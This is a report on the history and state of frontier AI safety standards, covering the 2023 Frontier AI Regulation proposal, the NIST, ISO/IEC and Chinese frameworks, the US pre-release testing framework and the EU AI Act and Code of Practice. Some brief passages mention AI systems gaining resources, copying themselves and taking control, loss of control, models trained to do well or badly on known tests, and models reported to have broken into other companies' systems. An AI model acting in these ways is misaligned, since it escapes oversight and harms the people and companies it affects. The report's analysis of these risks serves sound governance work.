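# Safety standards for frontier AI models as a building block of regulation

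## 2019 to 2023: the proposal and its origins

A safety standard for frontier AI models sets out how developers should test the models, decide on their release and monitor them afterwards. Frontier AI models are highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. In July 2023, 24 academics, lawyers, policy researchers and company staff proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) that governments regulate such models, with standards as the starting point. They named three building blocks: processes for setting standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. They expected standards to supply most of the substance of any regulatory regime, whatever form the rest of it took.

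The proposal relies on an institution much older than AI, and its strengths and weaknesses come largely from there.

### How standards bodies work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards bodies with a secretariat in Geneva. *Consumers and Standards*, ISO's guide for consumer representatives, defines a standard as a document that gives rules or guidance for common and repeated use, agreed by consensus among experts and approved by a recognised body. Companies, consortia and government departments also write standards. ISO works on information technology standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC can write standards that support EU law.

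Standards bodies follow different procedures, but *Standards at a glance*, a guide from the UK's AI Standards Hub, describes six stages common to them all. At ISO, a national member usually makes the proposal. According to ISO, the countries on the relevant committee then have three months to vote. A simple majority must approve the proposal, and at least five countries must actively support the work and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group, where they sit as individuals rather than national delegates, and write drafts until they agree. The parent committee comments and votes on the result. In the enquiry stage that follows, every ISO member has three months to vote and to collect comments from interested parties in its country. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If it then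 passes a final two-month vote with the same thresholds, ISO publishes it as a standard.

The three fixed-length ballots take eight months in total. The whole process takes about three years on average, according to ISO figures from around 2012. Members review each standard at least once every five years. Consensus here means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, and it does not require unanimity.

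A standard stays voluntary until a law refers to it. If the law names a dated edition, companies must follow that edition until lawmakers change the reference. If the law names the latest edition, the standards body can change what companies must do by revising the standard. A law can also rely on an official list of standards, in which case authorities presume that a product complies with the law if it meets a standard on the list.

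### The 2019 precursor

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, made the case for AI standards four years earlier. Cihon worried that governments competing for AI companies might relax their oversight, and that laboratories competing with each other might neglect safety. International standards could spread safe practices and give rival states and laboratories shared rules on which to build trust. They could also make AI development more efficient, although faster progress was part of the worry. Cihon argued that safety standards with real enforcement, and the trust that came with them, would counter this problem.

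The report's most useful idea is that companies have an incentive to adopt some standards on their own but not others. Manufacturers adopt the common Wi-Fi protocol unprompted because it lets their devices work with more equipment. With a pollution standard, the company bears the cost and outsiders get the benefit, so each company does best by leaving the effort to others. AI safety standards have the same problem, so like pollution standards they need an institution behind them, whether a regulator, a demanding customer or a certifier.

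Cihon's precedents show that companies will sometimes seek certification even when it is expensive. By 2017 ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, even though certification involves regular, intensive audits and can cost more than $100,000 per facility. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries. IEC 61508, a general standard for assessing operating risks and reducing them to a tolerable level, led to versions for road vehicles and nuclear power plants. Cihon noted that ISO 14001 had plainly not solved the larger environmental problems.

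Governments and companies have several reasons to adopt standards that are nominally voluntary. World Trade Organization rules press member states to base product regulations on international standards. Governments write standards into regulations and purchasing contracts, multinational companies impose them on suppliers, and compliance can lower insurance premiums or offer some protection in a lawsuit. But the trade rules cover only products and their related processes, and Cihon knew of no precedent for a standard governing fundamental research. Market pressure is also weaker for practices further removed from what customers buy. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because someone could steal or misuse a dangerous model before its developer sells access to it.

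Cihon's recommendations were mainly for AI laboratories and researchers. Among leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into the ISO and IEC work on AI, and none sat on its British counterpart. Cihon wanted laboratories to build expertise in standards work and researchers to join the committees. Groups such as the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI firms, could write their own standards and later transfer them to ISO, as Adobe had done with the PDF format. Cihon also wanted researchers to work out what safety standards should contain and how they spread, and to use the standards to build a culture of responsibility. One prototype was a checklist for researchers to complete before starting a project. In a more developed version, laboratories would obtain third-party certification, which might include real-time monitoring of their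 use of large amounts of computing hardware.

Cihon thanked Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe for comments. All three became lead authors of the 2023 paper, which also acknowledges Cihon.

### From company practice to legal requirement

Anderljung and colleagues first asked governments to start and support a lasting process for developing safety standards. They wanted it to involve many parties, including at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. ISO's classification of participants is wider, with separate categories for trade unions and for testing and certification bodies.

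Developers, working with civil society and academia, first try out practices that make development and release safer. These practices could become best practices and standards, then enter national and international standards, and eventually form the basis of legal requirements. The proposal does not specify who decides when a practice is ready for the next stage.

The paper describes standards specific to the most advanced models as still at an early stage in mid-2023. Among existing efforts, it lists the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary guidance and does not regulate AI companies. Another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had asked for public comments on AI assurance. Britain had set up its AI Standards Hub, and the European Commission had asked the European standards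 bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the coming AI Act.

Measuring dangerous capabilities was the harder problem. A requirement to test for them means little until people agree on the tests, and the authors admitted that "we currently lack a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods". Testers then relied largely on red-teaming, trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model with techniques they devised case by case. The authors wanted tests that work the same way across models, depend less on the tester's judgement and strongly indicate whether a model has the capability. Governments could help by funding research, seeding a market of independent testing and auditing organisations, and requiring such testing and auditing for the high-stakes systems they buy.

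The proposal aimed at international standards but did not name a body to write them. ISO and IEC, which were central to Cihon's plan, do not appear in the body of the paper, and ISO appears in the bibliography only as publisher of the consumer guide that supplied the definition above. Where the paper mentions international standards, it cites a web page on the EU's AI Act, apparently the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (2022), which explains how European standards turn vague legal requirements into concrete technical ones. One footnote suggests that a future global regime could take the form of an international standard-setting organisation, and another allows for building on existing institutions.

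### Four initial standards

The authors did not leave the content entirely to future committees. They proposed four standards to begin with, which they thought suitable for other general-purpose models too:

1. Assess risks thoroughly. A developer would check during and immediately after training whether the model can, say, help design a biochemical weapon, and compare the result with what people could do without the model.
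2. Bring in outside experts. A developer would give independent auditors and red-teamers enough access to test the model before release under conditions close to real use.
3. Match release to risk. If an assistant could help create vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer would have to add strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning (further training on new data). If no safeguard brought a severe risk down far enough, the developer would not release the model.
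4. Keep watching after release. A developer would repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model at short notice.

The paper says outside testers need skill with the latest models, as well as time and money, because a shallow audit can create false assurance. It says they should publish their findings or pass them to a regulator, taking care with proprietary and dangerous information, and should be able to examine changes to a released model before those changes take effect. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts by Jonas Schuett and others, in which 98% at least somewhat agreed that laboratories pursuing artificial general intelligence should commission third-party model audits and red-teaming. Who should choose and pay the auditors remains open.

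They expected stricter standards to follow for frontier models only. These might forbid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, or require a risk assessment before training begins.

### Visibility, compliance and the timing of law

Standards are useful only if developers follow them, and the other two building blocks are meant to help ensure that they do. Regulatory visibility means that officials have enough information to set sensible requirements and notice breaches. It could come from voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Compliance measures range from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that can name and fine offenders, to licensing. Under a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met the safety standards before releasing a new frontier model widely. A development licence would apply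 earlier, on the grounds that thieves can steal a model before release and that companies already use unreleased models internally.

The authors thought self-regulation was a valuable first step but probably insufficient. They offer less direct argument for this claim than its importance to the paper warrants. Their best support is their account of the risks: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards can fail after release, and capabilities spread quickly to people beyond regulators' reach. Much of the damage from one developer's carelessness would fall on the public, as in Cihon's pollution case. That case explains better than anything in the 2023 paper why goodwill might not hold under competition.

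Even so, they did not want binding rules straight away. They warned that premature government action "could risk ossification", meaning that early requirements could become fixed while the technology was still poorly understood. Badly aimed rules could also burden safety research and smaller developers. They would reserve licensing for activities where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and they thought licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive. In the meantime, they recommended that governments invest in standards, evaluation methods and expert staff, and ensure that any requirements were regularly updated through technically informed processes.

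They did not say how often or through which body this should happen. The omission matters because, by their own figures, competitors commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced AI result within one to two years, while an average ISO standard takes about three. A committee that started work when a dangerous capability first appeared would probably publish its standard after the capability had spread.

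### The risk of capture

A process that begins with company practice invites the objection that leading companies will write rules to suit themselves. They have the expertise, they can afford the compliance costs, and the first draft is based on what they already do. Bryson (2023) had already raised this concern in the January essay *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, worrying that standards too often serve regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests.

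The list of authors gives the objection some force. Four of the 24 listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and another had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Two listed Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. Most of the rest came from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A note on the first page warns that authorship does not imply that an individual author or their employer endorses every claim.

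Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that relying on private-sector expertise can tilt rules in industry's favour. They suggested involving many interest groups in rulemaking, drawing on independent expertise and reassessing regulations regularly. They also suggested that officials rotate between roles and observe a "cooling off" period before moving between a regulator and the companies it regulates. They said governments should consult academia and civil society in detail before implementing any of the proposals, and could subsidise compliance for smaller developers.

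Most of these safeguards apply to regulators. Under the paper's proposal, companies and committees would settle much of the text before a regulator adopted it, and the main protection at that stage is broad participation. That protection can be weak. Cihon's report describes how Microsoft, wanting ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. Cihon cited the episode to encourage AI laboratories that wanted a say in standards.

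## 2023 to 2026: voluntary guidance from NIST, ISO/IEC and China

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, six months before Anderljung and colleagues made their proposal. Congress had ordered it in 2020, and NIST wrote it over about 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organisations. That is close to the open process the proposal called for. But the framework covers every kind of AI system, from loan scoring to chatbots, and contains little guidance specific to the most capable models.

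### NIST's four functions

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and decides who is responsible for which risks. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it tests the system and tracks the risks it has found. Under "manage", it ranks those risks, decides whether to go ahead with the system and prepares for failures. Governing continues throughout, and organisations repeat the other functions as the system changes.

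NIST breaks the functions down into 72 outcomes. One is that the organisation has decided whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The framework also calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors, internal experts who did not build the system, or both, so a developer can follow it without showing the model to anyone outside the company.

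In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the four functions to models that produce text, images and other content. The profile describes 12 risks, including confident falsehoods, leaks of personal data and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It suggests just over 200 actions in response, including internal and external evaluations and red-teaming by people who did not help develop the model. NIST acknowledged that existing pre-release tests could be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use.

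One passage in the profile soon became outdated. It cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. Ten months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

### Draft guidance on misuse

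NIST's closest approach to a frontier standard is a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or NIST AI 800-1. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The first draft, of July 2024, set seven objectives for developers, with practices under each:

1. Anticipate misuse. The developer lists who might misuse a model and how, and estimates what a planned model will be able to do by looking at similar existing ones.
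2. Plan for it. The developer decides how much misuse risk it will accept and how it will stay within that limit.
3. Guard against theft. The developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
4. Measure the risk. The developer tests for dangerous capabilities and has red teams try to get past the safeguards.
5. Manage the risk before release. The developer matches the safeguards to the danger.
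6. Watch for misuse after release, and respond to it.
7. Tell the public an appropriate amount about the risks and how the developer handles them.

The list covers most of the four initial standards proposed in 2023 and gives theft more prominence. It is weaker on outside experts. The draft encouraged developers to promise not to punish independent safety researchers for good-faith testing, but this "safe harbour" does not commit developers to an independent assessment before release.

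NIST's second draft, published in January 2025, added appendices on evaluation methods and on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It gave more weight to marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could do without it. This change matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because critics feared the first draft would discourage their release. The second draft also addressed other companies in the supply chain, such as those that host models or build products on them.

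Five days after NIST released the second draft, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had prompted it. NIST still took comments until March 2025, but it had not issued a final version by the end of that year.

### The Berkeley profile

NIST invites others to write profiles that adapt its framework to a particular sector or technology. Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, led by Anthony Barrett, published one for general-purpose models in November 2023 and updated it to version 1.1 in January 2025.

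The Berkeley profile is more specific about risk tolerance than the general framework. The framework says only that an organisation should determine and document its tolerance, so a company could comply by documenting a very high one. The profile makes this a high-priority step and asks developers to set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks, then use them to decide at each major stage whether to continue with a model. NIST's framework supports this approach, since it says that development and deployment should safely stop where a system presents unacceptable risk. However, developers still choose their own thresholds, and the profile, like the framework, is voluntary.

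### ISO/IEC standards and what they miss

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, produced two relevant standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, decide how to treat them, consider the effects of its systems on people and society, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance but no requirements, and adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI.

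Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The auditors check whether the company has a working system for managing risk, but they do not test whether its models can help someone build a weapon. The certificate is therefore weak evidence on the question that most concerned Anderljung and colleagues.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most AI risk management standards address narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks). It gives both ISO/IEC documents as examples.

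Ziosi and colleagues identify a gap in anticipating misuse. Safety standards usually start with a product's intended use and then consider foreseeable misuse. A frontier model has no single intended use, and its capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools it can reach and the systems around it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for foreseeing its misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They also find uneven adoption of "model cards" and "system cards", which document a model's intended uses and limits. Companies could fix the documentation with existing tools, but researchers must develop a method for anticipating misuse before a committee can standardise it.

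ISO and ISO/IEC documents define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company that follows ISO 31000 may reasonably concentrate on its own objectives, but protecting the people exposed to a dangerous model requires the Guide 51 definition. Ziosi and colleagues therefore take the structure of their review from ISO 31000 but give priority to the content of Guide 51.

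They also warn that the safety practices emerging at frontier developers often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. This complicates the path laid out in 2023, in which company practices develop into national and international standards. A committee that adopted current practices unchanged could produce a frontier standard that conflicts with its older standards.

SC 42 has begun work on generative AI, including an amendment to its terminology standard and a red-teaming project in its AI testing series. Shared terms and test methods would help, but they would not define when a model is too dangerous to release.

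### China's framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 which, like NIST's framework, is guidance. It separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed models and poisoned data, from risks that arise in use, and pairs them with technical and organisational remedies. One of the risks it includes is that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans.

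TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025. It added a category for wider effects on society and the environment, gave more attention to loss of control and open-source models, and proposed grading risk by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. The revision came after one year, which is quick compared with ISO's five-year review cycle.

The committee's more detailed requirements test what a chatbot says to the public far more than whether a model is dangerous. Under a TC260 document of February 2024, providers of public chatbots must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a random sample of answers must be acceptable. The forbidden content includes political material as well as discrimination and other harms. Providers may run the assessment themselves or hire a third party. Regulators expect such an assessment before a public launch, which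 gives the technical document much of the force of law. TC260 turned these rules into a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

For frontier risks, the nearest Chinese counterpart to the Berkeley profile also comes from outside the standards committee. In 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a risk management framework that sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that developers should not cross.

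The shortage of testing arrangements extends well beyond China. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information up to August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had relatively well-developed institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and on verifying compliance. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance.

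### The US testing centre

In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST for such tests. The institute wrote the misuse draft and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and NIST has also retitled its general AI page, online since 2017, *Super intelligence*.

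The centre's work changed little at first after it was renamed. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). These agreements gave the government a version of the outside access called for in the 2023 proposal, and the centre published some of its findings.

The centre then stopped publishing reports. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order.

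### A framework few people have read

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach the threshold for "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", who include operators of critical infrastructure.

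The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was ready. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the tests measure hacking ability. The report came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Officials did not explain what metrics they would use or how they would report results. The published accounts of the tests do not mention biological weapons, a central example in the 2023 proposal.

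Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details of the White House's AI framework. Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed the draft at a meeting on August 4. Stan noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published.

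The framework would also exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Those models were then less capable than the best American ones. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for models the developer can withdraw.

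Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued. A first batch of 132 pages arrived in September, much of it blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. The administration had not published it by early November.

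One of the exemptions the government claimed for that document covers classified information. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The government may have classified some or all of the framework since then, or that report may have been wrong.

A good argument for hiding the tests is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and that detailed hacking tasks could help attackers. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted outside testers to handle dangerous information carefully. But the argument is harder to apply to the rest of the document, which Axios expected to contain terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. It also doesn't explain why the public cannot know how a company qualifies as a trusted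 partner.

Officials finished the framework within the 60 days allowed, far less time than ISO needs for its ballots alone. They saved time partly by leaving out the academics, consumer representatives and independent safety experts whom the 2023 proposal would have included. Regulatory capture is hardest to detect when, as happened here, large developers see the text and most of their critics do not.

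Participation may also not be fully voluntary. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but in June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini). That gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Anderljung and colleagues had kept licensing as a possible later step, after public standards had matured, but the government used its power to stop a release before it had a public standard.

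### Independence from developers and from the White House

Government testers are independent of AI developers, but someone also needs to check the government's work. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside body is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would take time and money, but it would keep the classified tests secret.

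CAISI's position has become less clear. On October 12, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. According to the same article, the centre has no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

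Some critics fear political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. When the centre was still publishing its evaluations, outside researchers could at least compare its conclusions with their own. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

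## 2023 to 2026: European standards and the problem of speed

The European Union passed the AI Act before it had the standards to support it. The Act, in force since August 2024, states its requirements in general terms and relies on standards for the technical detail. Anderljung and colleagues had expected the opposite order, with tested practices becoming standards and then law.

The Act treats systems and models separately. High-risk AI systems include safety components in regulated products and systems that sort job applicants, support the police or help run critical infrastructure. General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, and the Act classes the most capable as posing systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk, and frontier models exceed that threshold. All the standards the European Commission has requested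 under the Act so far are for high-risk systems. Developers of frontier models have a Code of Practice instead.

### How a standard gains legal effect

A standard written for the AI Act goes through seven steps:

1. Request. The Commission tells the European standards bodies which legal requirements to cover and by when. They may refuse, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they usually accept even when they doubt they can meet the date.
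2. Drafting. Experts in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, write the text. The standards bodies do not pay them, and they may not reveal working drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. Enquiry. National standards bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Their comments often conflict, and the experts sometimes settle a dispute by deleting the passage, which can leave part of the request unanswered.
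4. Formal vote. The national bodies accept or reject the revised text.
5. Publication. CEN and CENELEC issue the standard, usually for a fee.
6. Review. The Commission checks the standard against the Act.
7. Citation. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. After that, according to the European Commission, an authority that doubts a company's compliance has to disprove it. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption extends only to the requirements covered. Companies can still show compliance without following the standard.

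If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. These carry the same presumption of conformity, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same subject.

Following a standard can also reduce outside scrutiny. The Act lets providers of most high-risk systems used in sensitive areas assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they must bring in an independent assessment body.

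### Three years for the first standard

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by the end of April 2025. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and set a new deadline of 31 August, which the two bodies also missed.

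In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the regular working groups would see them for final comments. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. Experts would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next edition, so a standard could enter use with known objections unanswered.

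EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be completed. It went to a formal vote after all, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was almost three years and five months after the original request.

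EN 18286 sets out how providers of high-risk systems should organise the governance, documentation and life-cycle controls that Article 17 of the Act requires. That scope is more modest than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says "this standard changes everything". The Commission had asked for a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the existing management standard, did not match the Act's.

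The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026. It relies on another unfinished draft, on logging, transparency and human oversight, so delays to that draft can delay prEN 18228 as well.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk obligations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have taken effect. Systems used in sensitive areas now have until 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Parliament and the member states gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. They also noted that the common specifications,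 the Commission's fallback for missing standards, had not arrived either.

The process has drawn complaints about secrecy as well as delay. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how it reviews the standards and how open and inclusive the drafting is. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A year earlier, CEN and CENELEC had moved the hardest drafting into a smaller group.

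### The Code of Practice for frontier models

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and no committee was writing standards for them. The Commission's AI Office had started a separate process in September 2024 to draft a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, with comments from about 1,000 participants over three public drafts. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 proposal, was one of the vice-chairs. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the opening meeting and ten weeks after the Act's deadline for the code.

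Two of the three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models generally. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. Under these, a developer writes a safety framework and, before releasing a model, assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines in advance the levels of risk it will accept. It tests the model, adds safeguards, protects the weights from theft and sends the AI Office a report on the model. If the remaining risk is above the accepted level, the developer does not go ahead. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents, within two days if they seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

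The chapter comes close to the 2023 proposal on outside testing. Qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, must test the model for systemic risks before release. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. The developer may also skip it after searching early for suitable evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and finding none, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must also give independent evaluators free access for further research, again with an exception for similarly safe models. The developer still chooses the pre-release evaluators, so the Code, like the 2023 paper, leaves the question of their independence open.

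Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence, and the Commission takes its commitments into account when setting a fine. However, the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission does not have to rebut one before finding that a company followed the Code but broke the law.

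The original Act let the Commission make a voluntary code binding by approving it through a formal implementing act, which gave the code general validity across the EU. In July 2026, EU lawmakers also used the Omnibus to remove this power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. Companies can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

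Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to appoint experts partly makes up for developers' freedom to choose their own evaluators, although the Commission is unlikely to use it for every release.

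The Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, from MLex, reports that the Commission chose to test the Code first. Frontier developers in Europe therefore have no harmonised standard to follow, and nobody is officially working on one.

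### Slow procedure and missing agreement

The European record seems to support the common complaint that formal standards are too slow for AI. A standard can be late because the procedure is slow or because experts do not yet agree on what to write, and shorter ballots help only when the procedure is the cause.

The best study of the question is Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). They interviewed 50 people who write standards, use them or work for competing organisations, and used standards against bias in large language models as their case study. They found that both causes contributed.

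Companies update language models far more often than ISO can finish a standard. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Efforts to include more people sometimes slowed the work further, because members who joined late reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled. ISO and IEC have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi consider these routes still too slow, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own text approved.

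The lack of agreement is harder to fix, because a committee that works by consensus cannot settle disagreements by a vote. For an older system that sorts people into groups, such as one that shortlists job applicants, researchers can compare selection rates and have several established ways to correct a disparity. A language model produces text for many purposes, and its bias may appear in a stereotype rather than a decision. Experts have not agreed on how to measure fairness in such text. Laws also differ between countries. An American rule of thumb treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as a sign of discrimination. One interviewee said that applying a standard built on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

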